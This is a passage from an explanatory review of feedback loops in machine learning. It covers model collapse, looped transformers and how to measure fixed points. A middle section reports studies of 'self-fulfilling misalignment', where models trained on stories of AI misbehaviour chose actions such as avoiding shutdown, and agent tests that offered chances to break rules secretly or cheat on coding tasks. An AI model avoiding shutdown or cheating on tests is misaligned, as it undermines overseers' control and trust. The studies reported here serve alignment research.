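A constant share of real data is sufficient but not necessary to keep the error bounded, as *Position* (2025) stresses. When data accumulate, the error can stay bounded even though the real share falls towards zero. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title for repeated Gaussian estimation when training treats real and generated data alike. Part of the remaining dispute is about what "collapse" means. Some researchers use it for any lasting loss of quality, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues reserve it in their theory for errors that grow without limit.

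### Training text about AI

Training data also describe AI systems, often as deceptive or eager for power. Some researchers worry that models will learn to behave as these texts describe, and call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch.

The researchers trained a baseline model on 550 billion tokens of mostly ordinary web text. For a second model, they filtered out most discussion of AI. They trained two more on the baseline's data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and considering bad behavior but rejecting it for the other. Each model then answered questions, on topics such as avoiding shutdown, that offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The questions came in two sets, and the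 researchers had written synthetic documents around only the first.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of the positive stories carried over to the second set of questions, but the harm from the negative ones did not. After further training to make the models helpful and safe, and with a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with positive stories still chose the misaligned action much less often than the baseline (9% of the time, compared with 34%). The positive stories also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2–4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per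 condition, and a choice between two written options is weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent.

This experiment tests the effect of text about AI on models' behaviour, which is half of a feedback loop. It doesn't test how models' behaviour affects what people write about AI. Even the direction of the first effect is uncertain, because after the further training, the model given negative stories chose misaligned actions less often than the baseline did. If that result were typical, gloomy writing about AI would lead to better-behaved models, and the loop would dampen misalignment instead of amplifying it.

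OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, repeated the test on a model similar to its o4-mini. Researchers added about 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents after pretraining, then trained the model to reason. On the original multiple-choice questions, the models ranked as expected, but the gaps were smaller. In most tests of ordinary conversation, positive and negative stories had similar effects, and both models did at least as well as a model trained on neither. This suggests that training on text about alignment mattered more than whether the stories were positive or negative. In tests of agents, which included opportunities to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks, average scores did not differ significantly.

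Later training can also reverse what a model learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a shipping world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs. They trained a model with 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules for choosing crews, then on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter later favoured a more expensive crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice reduced this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

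The effect also depended on the type of later training. In a smaller model, documents about the charter raised the rate of following it by 34 percentage points after supervised training, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods. They also cite more favourable evidence from Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that documents about a model's constitution improved its behaviour in unfamiliar agentic tests, and that the improvement could persist through reinforcement learning.

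### Networks that iterate towards an answer

Looped transformers have a built-in feedback loop that applies the same layers repeatedly, which lets them spend more steps on harder problems. Ideally, the internal state settles at a fixed point that encodes the answer. In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) asks when this can work.

Convergence alone is easy to achieve and can be useless. The rule x → 0.5x + 0.3 is a contraction that converges to 0.6 from every starting value, so a network that followed it and received the problem only as the starting value would converge to the same answer for every problem. The rule x → 0.5x + 0.3u, which takes the problem u as input again at each step, converges to 0.6u, so the answer depends on the problem. Labovich calls this repeated input "recall".

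A network without recall can have several fixed points, with the problem determining which one it reaches. But Labovich proves that, for almost all parameter settings, these points are isolated, so the network can only reach one of a discrete set already determined by training. As the state converges to an attracting point, the effect of small changes in the problem also fades exponentially, so gradient descent receives little signal.

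Labovich trained small, single-layer networks on chess, sudoku and prefix sums, which are running totals of a sequence of bits. The prefix-sum networks were trained on 32-bit sequences and tested on 512-bit ones, where those without recall scored 0% in every configuration. Networks without recall had some success on chess and sudoku, where the problem size stays the same, but they always scored far below networks with recall on the harder problems.

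Recall works most reliably when combined with outer normalisation, which rescales the state after each pass. According to the theory, the combination gives attracting fixed points that vary smoothly with the problem, over a broad enough range of parameters for training to find them. Accuracy across the tasks and designs followed this prediction. Labovich selected the best networks by their accuracy on hard problems after 500 passes, which favours networks whose answers do not deteriorate with extra passes. Good accuracy after 500 passes does not prove that the internal state has stopped changing. Labovich also notes earlier work in which stable networks with recall failed on harder problems.

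### How to measure a fixed point

An experimenter can run a looped transformer for hundreds of extra passes and record how far its state moves each time. If the loop includes people, someone has to measure every stage and express the result in the same units as the starting state. For example, let x be the share of articles that portray AI systems as misaligned. Suppose a model trained on text with x = 0.2 leads people to write new articles with x = 0.3, while a model trained on text with x = 0.6 leads to new articles with x = 0.5. If the share in the new articles depends continuously on the share in the training text, then for some value between 0.2 and 0.6 the two shares are equal, by the same argument that shows the traffic service has an accurate announcement.

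To find out whether the loop converges to that share, experimenters need to run it for several rounds from different starting points. If two runs are 0.08 apart, then 0.04 and then 0.02, the loop may be a contraction with a factor of about one half. In that case, a state that moves by 0.01 in the next round is at most 0.02 from the fixed point. With many variables, the starting points need to differ in many directions, because a loop can shrink some differences and enlarge others. Experimenters also need to repeat the runs with different random seeds to separate the loop's movement from training noise.

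If data accumulate, updates may be small only because the data set has grown. Experimenters could test for this by adding a batch of distorted data and continuing the loop. A loop with a steady supply of real data would gradually undo the distortion, while one that only accumulates its own output would keep part of it.

Training every model from scratch for such experiments would take a lot of computing. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100 graphics processor, so ten rounds from four starting points with three seeds each would take 2.4 million hours. When the team added the positive stories only in a final billion tokens of training, the misalignment rate after the later safety training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the stories appeared throughout. Researchers could therefore save computing by starting each round from the same pretrained model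 and repeating only the last stage.
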